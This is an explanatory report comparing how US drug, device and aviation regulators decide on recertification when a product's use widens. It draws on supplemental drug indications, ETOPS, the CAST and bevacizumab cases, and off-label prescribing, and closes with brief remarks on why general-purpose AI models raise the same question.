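# Recertification when a system's operating scope expands, in medicine, aviation and AI

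## What certification covers, and how its scope can widen

Certification is a decision by a public authority that a product meets the standard for a stated use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this decision for drugs and many medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes it for aircraft and the airlines that fly them. The FDA approves a drug for an indication, meaning a disease or condition in a stated group of patients, such as high blood pressure in adults. It clears a device for an intended use, so permission to sell a laser for hair removal does not cover selling it for eye surgery. The FAA approves an aircraft design against a list of safety rules, and an airline needs special approval to fly a twin-engine aircraft more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport.

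A system's operating scope is the set of uses, users, conditions and places for which an authority has approved it. For a twin-engine airliner, this includes its engines, the airline that flies it and how far it may fly from an airport. Recertification is a new decision by the approving body, based on new evidence, when a system or its use changes. For example, the FDA may examine new trials of a blood-pressure drug and add heart failure to its label. A gate is a rule that wider use may not begin until a named body has accepted evidence about that use. For example, a company may not sell a significantly modified medical device until the FDA has cleared it. Recertification can happen without a gate if the authority reviews a change only after it has taken effect.

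### A changed product, a changed use, and more use

Scope can widen because someone alters the product. For example, an aircraft maker might lengthen the fuselage or fit a larger engine, or a device maker might switch to a different plastic in a catheter. The altered product may do the same job as before, but the evidence on file comes from the old version.

The scope can also widen when the product stays the same but people put it to a new use. The old evidence is still true, but it does not cover the new use. For example, a trial in adults with epilepsy does not show whether the same tablet helps children with migraine. Under *Definitions and interpretations*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (which compiles the rules of US federal agencies), a drug can count as new because its use in a particular disease is new, even though it is not a new drug for another disease. A new dose,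 method or duration of treatment in the labelling can have the same effect.

Use can also grow without changing in kind, and regulators mostly leave this growth alone. Extended flights in twin-engine aircraft rose at least thirtyfold worldwide, from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, according to the rule that codified the FAA's guidance on such flights (FAA, 2007). Airlines needed approval to fly further from an airport, but not to fly the same approved route ten times as often. Drug and device manufacturers likewise don't need a new decision, however many patients use their products or units they sell.

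This is reasonable in one respect, since a risk to each passenger that is acceptable on the first flight should arguably still be acceptable on the millionth. Engines were also becoming more reliable, and the FAA put the rate of engine shutdowns in flight at less than half the level of the 1980s. But thirty times as many flights at half the rate would still mean about fifteen times as many shutdowns, if the flights stayed about as long. Only the rate matters to a passenger choosing a flight, but the count also matters to anyone concerned with the total harm or with a kind of accident that must not happen even once.

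How much a system is used also determines what people can learn about its faults. If a fault occurs on average once in 50,000 engine-hours, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it has never occurred in a fleet with 5,000 engine-hours, while it should have occurred about twenty times in a fleet with a million. Wider use therefore exposes more people to rare faults, but it is also how those faults are found. The FAA relied on this second effect when it let airlines and manufacturers use their record on shorter routes to qualify for longer ones.

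### Four regimes compared

To add an indication, a company files a supplemental application, which is a request to the FDA to change an approved drug or its labelling. The maker of the blood-pressure drug would file one to add heart failure. The company must supply substantial evidence, the legal standard of proof that a drug works. This evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations, such as a trial that randomly assigns patients to the drug or a placebo. Doctors don't have to wait for approval to prescribe the drug for a use its label doesn't list, such as migraine. This is called off-label use.

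Many devices reach the market by a less demanding route called 510(k) clearance. Under it, the FDA permits the sale of a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate device. A company with a new infusion pump, for example, would name an existing pump as the predicate.

In aviation, a type certificate is the authority's approval of the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller, and an amended certificate covers a changed version, such as a longer model of the same airliner. The certification basis is the set of safety rules, each in its edition of a stated date, that a particular design must meet, so two airliners on sale in the same year may have to meet different editions of the same seat rule. ETOPS rules govern when aircraft, mainly twin-engine ones, may fly beyond a set time from the nearest adequate airport, for example over the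 middle of an ocean. Regulators judge engines for this purpose by the in-flight shutdown rate, which is the number of shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours across the world fleet. Two shutdowns in 100,000 hours is a rate of 0.02.

| Regime | What triggers a new decision | Who decides | What evidence the authority asks for | What may be done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug indication | The company wants to add or modify an indication on the label | The FDA, on a supplemental application | Substantial evidence that the drug works in the new use, and data on its safety there | The company sells the drug under its existing label; doctors may prescribe it off-label |
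| Modified device (510(k) route) | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | The manufacturer judges whether the change crosses the line; if it does, the FDA decides on clearance | Data on the effects of the change, and a comparison with a predicate device | The company may sell the old version but not the changed one |
| Changed aircraft | A change to the approved design; the depth of review depends on whether it is minor, major or "significant" | The FAA | Data showing that the change, and the areas it affects, meet the applicable safety rules | Aircraft of the existing design keep flying; a major change waits for approval |
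| ETOPS | An airline wants to fly a twin beyond 60 minutes from an adequate airport, or beyond the limit it already holds | The FAA, which approves the aircraft and the airline separately | Reliability of the aircraft and its engines, plus the airline's maintenance, flight planning and training | The airline flies within its existing limit |

A new disease is only one of the changes that can send a drug back to the FDA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) lists the labelling changes that make up an "efficacy supplement", including a revised dose, a new route of administration, a significantly different patient population and a move from prescription to over-the-counter sale. In that last case, the drug and the illness may both stay the same, but patients no longer need a doctor to prescribe it. The procedures for an original application also apply to a supplement, but under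 the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) the company need submit only the information that supports the change, so recertification takes less work than starting again, at least on paper.

The drug rules also treat widening and narrowing differently. *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, generally requires a company to get FDA approval before it distributes a drug with changed labelling. But the company may strengthen a warning, or remove a use that the evidence does not support, as soon as the FDA has received its supplement (the application for the change). Most changes to the summary at the top of the label still need approval first. The distinction is sound because delaying a warning exposes all the drug's patients to a danger the company already knows about, while delaying a new use deprives only some patients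 of a benefit.

Device law relies much more on the manufacturer. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k)* (2017) tells the company to do a risk-based assessment and make an initial decision on whether it must file. For many changes it doesn't have to, and it tests and documents the change under its own quality system, in records that an FDA investigator can ask to see. The weak point is the regulation's wording, because the decision depends on the words "major" and "significant". The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret these words differently, and it has been trying to clarify them almost since the device law was passed.

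A safeguard, meaning a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a system, can itself require a new review. The FDA says that a modification made to reduce a known risk probably requires a new 510(k), because a change intended to significantly affect safety is one that could do so. For example, a manufacturer might add an infusion pump alarm that sounds when air enters the line. The alarm could fail, or sound so often that nurses switch it off, and the evidence for the original clearance covers neither possibility.

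The FAA classifies a change to an aircraft as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or other characteristics that bear on airworthiness. Every other change is major. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to Type Certificates* normally requires the applicant to show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules in force on the date of the application. If the FAA finds that the change is not significant, however, the applicant may use an earlier edition of those rules, which can save a great deal of money. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft loses its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the manufacturer to apply for a new certificate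 when a change is so extensive that the FAA would need to investigate substantially the whole design again. The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in its first two years of service, flew under an amended certificate.

ETOPS is unusual among these cases because the approval covers the user as well as the product. An airline that buys an ETOPS-approved aircraft cannot fly it far from an airport until the FAA has approved the airline's operation, and the FAA grants limits beyond 180 minutes only to airlines that already have authority for 180. The drug rules cover users only by exception. The FDA does not assess whether a particular hospital is competent to use most medicines, but for some with serious risks it can require doctors, pharmacies or hospitals to obtain special certification first. ETOPS approval can also shrink. The FAA keeps monitoring the world fleet's engine shutdown rate after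 granting an approval, and if the rate rises above target it can order corrections or withdraw the approval.

### Where the rules came from

Aviation had a limit of this kind before medicine did. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), a circular that guides airlines through the approval process, traces the restriction on twin-engine aircraft to 1936, when an airline flying them had to show that there were landing fields at 100-mile intervals along the route. The 60-minute limit for aircraft with two or three engines followed in 1953. In June 1985, the FAA published the first ETOPS circular, which let approved airlines fly twins up to 120 minutes from an airport. In medicine, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety to the FDA before selling it. Amendments in 1962 also required proof that the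 drug worked, and the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 brought devices under comparable control.

Aviation began with a strict rule on changed products and loosened it before adopting the changed-product rule of June 2000. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) recounts that before the early 1940s, a manufacturer had to apply for a new type certificate under current standards even to offer an alternative engine. This was a small burden while the standards changed little. Once they began to change quickly, the FAA's predecessor kept the requirement only for quite extensive changes. Manufacturers could then amend a certificate repeatedly, with each version close to the last, until the current model differed considerably from the one the authority had first examined. Some aircraft in production in 2000 had evolved from models certificated 25 years earlier.

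The FAA did not call those aircraft unsafe, and it argued against simply restoring the old rule because forcing the latest standards onto parts that a change does not touch would be costly and could introduce new faults into designs with a good service record. As a compromise, it applied the latest standards to significant changes as far as practicable. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA must now also judge each change together with all the relevant earlier ones, which addresses the problem of small changes adding up.

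### Why the question arises for AI

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The same model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about symptoms. Its scope can widen in every way described above, sometimes within the same month. The developer updates the model, a customer builds it into a product for an untested purpose, and the number of users multiplies. A drug company needs the FDA's approval to make a major change to a drug, such as a new formulation, or to add a new purpose to its label. For most uses of AI, no authority makes a comparable decision, and the developer or the customer decides alone.

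Part of the difficulty is stating what the approved use of such a model would be. Designers of automated vehicles can specify an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive, such as dry city streets below 35 miles an hour. The European Union's AI Act defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change after release that affects a system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A provider that turned a tool for sorting customers' letters into one for ranking job applicants would make such a modification. Both ideas depend on someone having written down the intended conditions or purpose beforehand, which is easier for a car than for a model that will attempt almost any request.

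## Controlled trials for a new use of an approved drug

A drug's label lists its indications, so the company and the FDA can both tell when a proposed use falls outside the list. Companies extend these lists about as often as they bring out new drugs. Wang and Kesselheim (2015), in *Characteristics of efficacy evidence supporting approval of supplemental indications for prescription drugs*, report that the FDA approved 40 supplemental indications and 44 new drugs in 2014. One drug can gain many indications. The FDA first approved pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, for advanced melanoma in 2014, and Dhodapkar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of Clinical Studies Used for US Food and Drug Administration*, counted 19 more indications since then.

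### From the trial to the label

A company that wants to add heart failure as an approved use of its blood-pressure drug already knows which doses people tolerate and how fast the body clears the drug. *A Regulatory Roadmap for Repurposing*, a comparison of American, European and British rules, notes that the company may therefore need fewer early studies. It still needs proof that the drug helps people with heart failure.

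The company should agree on its plan with the FDA before it runs the main trial. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) recommends a meeting no later than the end of phase 2, the stage of mid-sized trials used to find a suitable dose.

The company then runs the pivotal trial, on which approval will depend. It recruits people with heart failure and randomly assigns each to the drug or to a control, perhaps a placebo on top of standard treatment. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the drug. Neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what, so their hopes can't bias the results. The company also chooses the main outcome and the statistical analysis in advance, because otherwise it could measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that favoured the drug.

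That main outcome, or endpoint, may be a clinical outcome, such as death or a stroke, that reflects how patients feel or whether they survive. It may instead be a surrogate, a measurement such as blood sugar or tumour size that is expected to predict a clinical outcome. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller, but they help only if they do predict the clinical outcome.

The company then files its supplemental application with the trial data and the proposed new label. FDA doctors and statisticians judge whether the effect is real and large enough to matter to patients, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks in this group. The FDA can refuse the new use on safety grounds even if the drug works. It aims to decide within ten months, or six for a priority application. If it agrees, it sends an approval letter, and the company can add the new use to the label and advertise it. If it refuses,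 the label stays the same.

Doctors and other outsiders usually can't read the FDA's reasons for approving a new use of a drug. The agency publishes its reviewers' reports on original applications, but for supplemental applications only the approval letter and the label are public, according to *Real-World Evidence in FDA Approvals for Labeling Expansion*. Wang and Kesselheim could find reviewers' reports for only a fifth of the supplemental indications in their ten-year sample, and for none of the 40 from 2014.

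### The legal standard from 1962 to 2026

The standard of proof, in section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, dates from the amendments of 1962. It requires substantial evidence, defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" by qualified experts. From these, such experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have its claimed effect "under the conditions of use prescribed, recommended, or suggested in the labeling". A new indication needs new evidence because it changes the label, and the drug must be shown to work as the label tells people to use it.

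The FDA long took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials. Requiring a second trial makes a false positive less likely. By convention, a trial of a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of a positive result by luck. The chance that two independent trials are both positive is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06 per cent. Prasad and Makary (2026) give the same figures in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*.

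In 1997 Congress amended the law to let the FDA accept "data from one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation and confirmatory evidence" if it judges them sufficient. The law has not required two trials since then, as the law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes. The FDA's 1998 guidance explained how it would apply the provision to both supplemental indications and new drugs. Practice has since changed considerably under the same law. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed all the novel drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals were most often based on one study.

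In February 2026, Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, who then ran its centre for biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. They argued that the two-trial habit dated from a time when companies knew little about how their drugs worked, whereas companies now know much more and can check whether a drug hits its target and changes the relevant chemistry in the body. They added that a second trial is poor protection if both trials compare the drug with an outdated treatment or use a dubious endpoint. The FDA might still ask for two trials if a drug's mechanism is vague, if the endpoint is short-term or a surrogate, or if the trial has some other flaw. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior FDA officials had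 concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

The draft guidance followed in June 2026. It does not change the statute, but the law firm Arnold & Porter thinks it may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). As far as is known, the FDA has not finalised it. The FDA's web page still listed it as a revised draft in late August, and the comment period ran until September 22, 2026, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). A final version by early October would be unusually quick. The most recent final guidance on the subject is from 1998.

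### Routes to a new indication in the 2026 draft

A company can still run two or more trials. The FDA says two different trials may be more persuasive than two identical ones, because the same hidden flaw is less likely to affect both. The draft also describes three routes that require fewer trials.

On the related-indication route, the company runs one trial in the new disease and points to the trials behind an earlier approval for a closely related one. The FDA compares three things to decide whether two indications are close enough:

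- the disease process, meaning what goes wrong in the body in each disease;
- the drug's mechanism, meaning how it acts in each;
- the endpoints, meaning what the trials in each disease measured.

An example is a cancer drug approved for patients whose tumours have resisted other treatment, which the company now wants to offer as a first treatment for the same cancer. Another is an antibiotic that works against similar bacteria in a different part of the body. Trials of other drugs in the same class can also serve as confirmation if those drugs act alike and have had consistent effects.

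On the single-trial route, the company has no such related evidence, so its one trial must be "highly persuasive". The trial should enrol a broad range of patients at several sites, including enough patients in the United States, and compare the drug with current care. Its endpoint should matter to patients, such as death or irreversible harm, and its results should hold up across secondary endpoints and the main patient groups. If the trial meets these conditions, the early-phase evidence that justified starting it may be enough to confirm its result. If scientists understand the disease and the drug poorly, however, the FDA may want a stricter statistical threshold than the usual 2.5 per cent. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA has not given disease-specific examples of what "highly persuasive" means.

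A company can extend a drug's approval from adults to children without a new efficacy trial by relying on what the FDA already knows about the drug in adults. This practice, called extrapolation, requires evidence that the disease takes a similar course in both groups, that the drug behaves similarly in the body and that patients respond to it similarly. The same reasoning can cover a new dose, or a tablet in place of an injection, if the drug reaches similar levels in the blood. The FDA may still want new safety data.

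For serious or rare diseases, the FDA may also accept weaker support, such as laboratory evidence that a drug corrects the single faulty gene behind a disease, or a threshold looser than 2.5 per cent. The legal standard stays the same in all these cases, but the FDA varies how much uncertainty it will accept.

The three comparisons on the related-indication route concern whether the drug will work, not whether it will harm the new patients more than the original ones. The FDA considers harm separately when it weighs benefits against risks, and says that a trial large enough to prove an effect may still be too small or too short to show that the drug is safe.

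### How much evidence new indications have had

Wang and Kesselheim examined 295 supplemental indications, for 164 drugs, that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. They sorted them into 137 new indications, 93 modifications of an existing one and 65 expansions to a new group of patients, including 61 for children. For each, they read the label to see what the main trials compared the drug with and what outcomes they measured.

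| | New indication | Modified indication | New patient group | Original approvals of the same drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one trial against another treatment | 30% | 51% | 11% | 45% |
| At least one trial with a clinical outcome | 32% | 30% | 22% | 39% |

For new indications, the gap is statistically significant in the first row but not in the second. A low figure in the first row is consistent with the law, which requires a company to show only that a drug works, not that it beats the alternatives. But it means that a doctor choosing between the new use and an existing treatment often has no direct comparison to go on. Expansions to new patient groups had the weakest evidence. For about a third of these, the trials had no comparison group, and for nine of the 65 there was no efficacy trial, so the FDA relied on studies in adults.

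Labels don't describe blinding, trial size or duration consistently, so Wang and Kesselheim could not compare them. Dhodapkar and colleagues could, because they also used the public trial registry and earlier research on FDA files. They took the 146 new indications that the FDA approved from 2017 to 2019, for 107 drugs, and compared them with the original approvals of the same drugs. Only 15.8 per cent of the new indications rested on two or more pivotal trials, against 44.0 per cent of the original ones. (The paper's confidence interval for the second figure runs from 33.7 to 42.6 and so doesn't contain it, which must be a misprint somewhere.)

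About three-quarters of the new indications had at least one randomised trial, and a little under half had one with a clinical outcome. Neither figure differed significantly from that for original approvals. New indications were more likely to have a trial of at least a year (55 per cent, against 28 per cent of original approvals). Dhodapkar and colleagues conclude that the FDA holds both kinds of approval to a consistent standard. That seems right about the design of the trials, but it is harder to reconcile with the difference in their number.

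Factors other than being a second use probably explain part of that difference. The original approvals date back as far as 1991, and the FDA was accepting single trials more often by 2017. Cancer also made up 53 per cent of the new indications but 42 per cent of the originals, and cancer drugs tend to be approved on fewer and less rigorous trials. Even outside cancer, though, only 20.6 per cent of the new indications had two trials.

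The 2026 change may matter less for new uses than for new drugs, because one trial was already normal for a new use. But it may affect new uses indirectly. On the related-indication route, a company relies on the trials behind its drug's first approval, and there may now be only one of those. Each indication could then rest on one trial and partly on the other indication, a little like an airliner approved through a long chain of amendments.

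### Whether earlier evidence justifies less new evidence

Dhodapkar and colleagues give arguments for and against a lower standard of evidence for new uses. Doctors already prescribe approved drugs for other uses with little or no evidence, so a lower standard might at least encourage companies to run some trial. But an approved drug is already widely available, and the FDA could take the opportunity to require larger and longer trials that would show its long-term risks.

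The case for requiring less evidence is partly arithmetic and depends on how likely the new use was to work before testing. Suppose companies test 1,000 possible new uses, of which 100 really work, in trials that detect a real effect nine times out of ten. One trial each would give 90 correct successes and about 22 false ones, so about a fifth of the successes would be false. If companies had enough earlier evidence to choose 1,000 uses of which 500 worked, one trial each would give 450 correct successes and about 12 false ones.

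| Share of tested uses that really work | False successes after one trial | False successes after two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

Knowing more about a drug therefore reduces the need for a second trial, as the FDA suggests, but it takes a great deal of knowledge to replace one. Two trials of a use with a 10 per cent chance of working give as much confidence as one trial of a use that already had about an 80 per cent chance. An antibiotic used against the same bacteria in a different organ might start with that high a chance, but a drug used for a merely similar disease probably wouldn't.

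In this example, requiring a second trial would also reduce the number of real uses that pass from 90 to 81 out of 100. The table covers only errors due to chance. If a trial measures the wrong thing, repeating it will give the same wrong answer.

### Encainide and flecainide after a heart attack

In the mid-1980s the FDA approved two drugs, flecainide and encainide, for serious rhythm disturbances in the heart's main pumping chambers. Many people who survive a heart attack have a milder disturbance, extra beats that they may not notice, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Because the drugs were good at suppressing extra beats, most cardiologists expected them to save lives in these patients too, and many doctors were already prescribing them for this purpose.

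The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for a trial to find out, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Investigators recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first gave each patient a drug openly and kept only those who responded on the surrogate measure, meaning that the drug suppressed their extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

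The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989, well before the planned end. Echt and colleagues published the full results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3 per cent), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people who took the drugs. Most of the extra deaths came from heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

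CAST was not part of a supplemental application, but it shows what one can and can't infer from an earlier approval. Two of the FDA's three comparisons would have looked favourable, since the drugs acted on the heart in the same way and suppressed extra beats in both groups. The third, the disease process, was more doubtful because these patients had recently damaged hearts, but a company could have made a respectable case that the indications were closely related. Extending the approval without a new trial would have been a disaster. So would relying on trials that counted extra beats, because even two of them would have succeeded while the drugs killed people. CAST found the harm because it counted deaths and had a placebo group.

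The balance of risks had also changed. A drug that sometimes causes a fatal heart rhythm may be worth taking for a patient who would probably die without it, but not for one whose risk of dying is already low. The same concern applies to the FDA's own example of moving a cancer drug to earlier treatment, because people in a milder stage of a disease have less to gain from a drug and may face the same risk of harm. In that case, though, the new trial would at least include the earlier-stage patients.

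After the trial, the FDA restricted both drugs to life-threatening disturbances of the main pumping chambers. Encainide's maker took it off the market in 1991. Flecainide is still on sale, and the FDA later approved it for some disturbances of the upper chambers in patients without structural heart disease, for whom it is less dangerous.

### Bevacizumab and breast cancer

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, blocks a signal that tumours use to grow new blood vessels. The FDA approved it for advanced colorectal cancer in 2004, after a trial in which it lengthened typical survival by nearly five months, and later for a form of lung cancer. In February 2008 the FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer, although its advisory committee had voted 5 to 4 against. The evidence was one unblinded trial, in which adding bevacizumab to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel delayed the growth of the cancer or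 death by about five and a half months, but the women who took it did not live significantly longer.

The FDA used accelerated approval, which lets it accept an endpoint reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, with further trials to follow. Genentech, the drug's maker, supplied two trials that combined bevacizumab with several kinds of chemotherapy. They found delays in disease progression of about one to three months, again with no gain in survival. The drug could also cause severe high blood pressure, bleeding, heart failure and holes in the stomach or intestines. In 2010 the advisory committee voted 12 to 1 to remove the indication, and in December the FDA proposed to do so. Genentech contested the proposal at a public hearing, where patients testified that the drug had kept them alive. Margaret Hamburg, the commissioner, withdrew the indication in November 2011. The drug remained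 approved for colorectal, lung, kidney and brain cancer.

Prasad and Makary argue that even several trials can mislead if the endpoint is dubious, and trials of encainide and flecainide that counted only extra heartbeats would have misled. But bevacizumab is a good argument for a second trial. The first trial for the new use was randomised and had over 700 patients, and earlier trials had shown that the drug worked in other cancers, yet the effect shrank when Genentech tested it again. Prasad and Makary's exceptions might have caught the problem, since delaying tumour growth is not the same as lengthening life. Under the default alone, one positive trial and success in other cancers could look like enough.

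The case also shows that an authority can withdraw approval for one use of a product and leave the others in place, because it approved each use separately and kept the evidence for each apart. But the removal lagged well behind the news that prompted it. Breast cancer stayed on the label for three years and nine months, including eleven months after the FDA formally proposed removing it.

### Delay, expense and old drugs

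A pivotal trial can take years and, by estimates that Prasad and Makary cite, costs between 30 and 150 million dollars. In the sample from 2017 to 2019, the typical trial for a new indication lasted 46 weeks, and the typical cancer trial 95 weeks. These figures exclude the time needed to plan the trial, recruit patients and get through the FDA's review. If the drug works, the wait harms the patients it would have helped in the meantime. Doctors can prescribe it off-label, which helps some patients, but insurers may refuse to pay for an expensive drug that isn't approved for that use.

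The wait is sometimes longer than the evidence warrants. Regulators approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, and Prasad and Makary point out that the fall in deaths afterwards was visible in national cancer statistics. Few new uses will have such large effects, and it is hard to predict which will.

The expense of trials also affects which new uses get tested. A company with years of patent protection left on a costly cancer drug has good reason to pay for another trial. Once cheap generic copies are on sale, the original maker may earn little from proving a new use, because pharmacists can dispense the copies for that use too. US law offers three years of protection for a new use that needed new clinical trials, but it covers only that use, and this substitution makes it easy to get round. The makers of encainide and flecainide had even less reason to pay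 for a trial like CAST, which the public funded instead. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs to heart-attack survivors, so a trial could only confirm those sales or end them.

Strong incentives do work. Under the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act, a company that studies its drug in children can earn six more months without generic competition, which can be worth far more than the study costs. This probably helps explain why nearly all the expansions to new patient groups that Wang and Kesselheim found were for children. But a small study without a comparison group earns the same reward as a rigorous one, and Wang and Kesselheim suggest replacing the reward with one that encourages better trials.

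A cheaper alternative would be to use the records that doctors and insurers already keep. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress told the FDA to explore this, including for new indications. Dhodapkar and colleagues are cautious because an earlier study by some of them found that existing records could reproduce few of the most influential recent trials. The records lacked too much of the necessary data.

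## Prescribing records and court rulings on use outside the label

The rules on new trials apply to a drug's manufacturer but not to doctors, who may prescribe the drug off-label without filing anything with the FDA. Similarly, people may use a general-purpose AI model for tasks its developer never tested. In 2001 the US Supreme Court called off-label use "accepted and necessary", as quoted in the law firm Steptoe's account of the legal disputes over the practice.

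The approval requirement for new uses therefore has a large gap, which the law covers only indirectly, by restricting the manufacturer. The FDA and the Justice Department have long argued that a company promoting an off-label use is selling its drug for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved. Since the 1990s, companies and their allies have argued in court that this restriction violates their right to free speech, and they have often won.

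### How common off-label use is

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) is the best-known national count. It used a 2001 survey in which American doctors reported which drugs they used for which diagnoses. For 160 common drugs, it checked whether the FDA had approved each use and, if not, how much scientific support the use had. About 150 million reported uses, or 21 per cent, were off-label, and 73 per cent of those had little or no support, so about 15 per cent of all use was both unapproved and poorly supported.

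The off-label share was 46 per cent for anticonvulsants and for heart drugs (excluding those for blood pressure and cholesterol), 81 per cent for the antidepressant amitriptyline and 83 per cent for the epilepsy drug gabapentin. Among psychiatric drugs, 96 per cent of off-label use had little or no support.

These figures are 25 years old, and later American research has mostly covered single drugs or specialties. A somewhat newer estimate comes from Eguale and colleagues (2016), who followed patients of primary care clinics in Quebec who began taking drugs between 2005 and 2009. The rates in their paper, *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, imply that off-label use made up roughly a tenth of the time patients spent on these drugs. This is about half the American share, but the two aren't strictly comparable, because the American figure is based on doctors' reports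 and the Canadian one on months of treatment.

Off-label prescriptions are hard to count because an American prescription usually names the drug and dose but not the disease. A pharmacist who fills a prescription for gabapentin may not know whether it is for epilepsy or back pain. The Quebec clinics used an electronic record system that let doctors enter the reason for each drug and how the treatment turned out. Eguale and colleagues recommend designing other record systems to do the same, so that researchers can monitor the safety of on-label and off-label use.

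### Adverse events in the Quebec records

The cohort had 46,021 patients, who received 151,305 new prescriptions. Eguale and colleagues followed each prescription until the patient stopped the drug or the study ended in December 2010, and found 3,484 adverse drug events. The rate per 10,000 person-months was 12.5 events for on-label use, 19.7 for off-label use, and 21.7 for off-label use without strong evidence. A person-month is one person taking a drug for one month.

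Off-label use was associated with one more adverse event than on-label use for about every 116 years of treatment. The added risk to one patient is small, but across a country it amounts to a substantial number of events. After adjusting for other differences between patients, Eguale and colleagues found that the risk was 44 per cent higher for off-label use in general and 54 per cent higher for off-label use without strong evidence. Other factors mattered more. For instance, patients taking five to seven drugs had more than three times the risk of the comparison group.

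The study was observational, so it cannot show that off-label prescribing caused the extra events. Doctors often prescribe a drug off-label after the approved ones have failed, and those patients may be sicker to begin with. Adjusting for recorded differences reduced the excess from 58 per cent to 44 per cent, but nobody knows how much further better records would have reduced it. Doctors may also be quicker to record a side effect when they already have doubts about the prescription. The study measured only harm, so a patient whose pain eased but who felt dizzy could count against off-label use.

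One result is harder to explain by sicker patients alone. Where strong evidence supported the off-label use, the adjusted risk was only 10 per cent higher than for on-label use, and the difference was not statistically significant. If off-label patients were sicker, this group should also have had more adverse events. The result suggests that the risk depends on the evidence for a use, whether or not that evidence has reached the label. But doctors may save poorly supported uses for their most difficult cases, which could also produce this pattern. Eguale and colleagues also slightly overstate the result when they call the risk "the same", since their confidence interval runs from 12 per cent lower to 38 per cent higher.

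### When doctors have good reason

The case for off-label use is perhaps strongest in cancer. The FDA typically approves a cancer drug for one type of tumour at one stage, often after certain earlier treatments. A patient who has run out of approved options may have a tumour in another organ with the mutation the drug targets. Some cancers are also so rare that no company is likely to pay for a pivotal trial. Since 1993 federal law has provided for Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to cover off-label cancer drugs when recognised reference works support the use. The editors of those works in effect carry out a second, lighter review.

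Companies have usually tested drugs in adults first, and sometimes only in adults, so a children's doctor may have to choose between prescribing off-label and not treating the child. But a child's body can process a drug quite differently from an adult's, and Eguale and colleagues note that earlier research identified off-label use as an important contributor to preventable adverse events in children.

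Doctors also prescribe outside the label for more ordinary reasons, such as avoiding an interaction with another drug or allowing for a patient's sensitivities, as Radley explained when Dartmouth (2006) announced his study. But plausible reasons can be wrong. Cardiologists had them for giving encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors, and only a placebo-controlled trial revealed that the drugs were killing patients.

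Doctors' freedom to prescribe outside the label also limits the effect of the FDA withdrawing an indication. When the agency removed breast cancer from bevacizumab's label in 2011, Genentech could no longer market the drug for that use, but doctors could still prescribe it.

### How promotion becomes an offence

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not directly forbid a company to promote an off-label use. Prosecutors reach that result through the idea of intended use, meaning the purpose for which the company is selling the product. Steptoe sets out their reasoning, which runs as follows:

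1. Advertisements, sales scripts and training talks show what use the company intends.
2. If the FDA hasn't approved that use, the drug counts as an unapproved new drug for it.
3. The label must carry adequate directions for the intended use, and it has none for this one, so the drug is "misbranded".
4. Shipping an unapproved or misbranded drug between states is a crime.

The company can't fix the problem by printing the missing directions, because it needs the FDA's approval to add a use to the label. The offence is a misdemeanour even without intent to deceive, and a felony if the company intended to defraud or mislead. Since 2021, FDA regulations have made clear that a company does not commit the offence merely by knowing that doctors prescribe its drug off-label.

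Under the False Claims Act, a company may also be liable for bills sent to public health programmes if it persuades doctors to prescribe for off-label uses the programmes don't cover. An employee who reports the scheme can receive a share of the money the government recovers.

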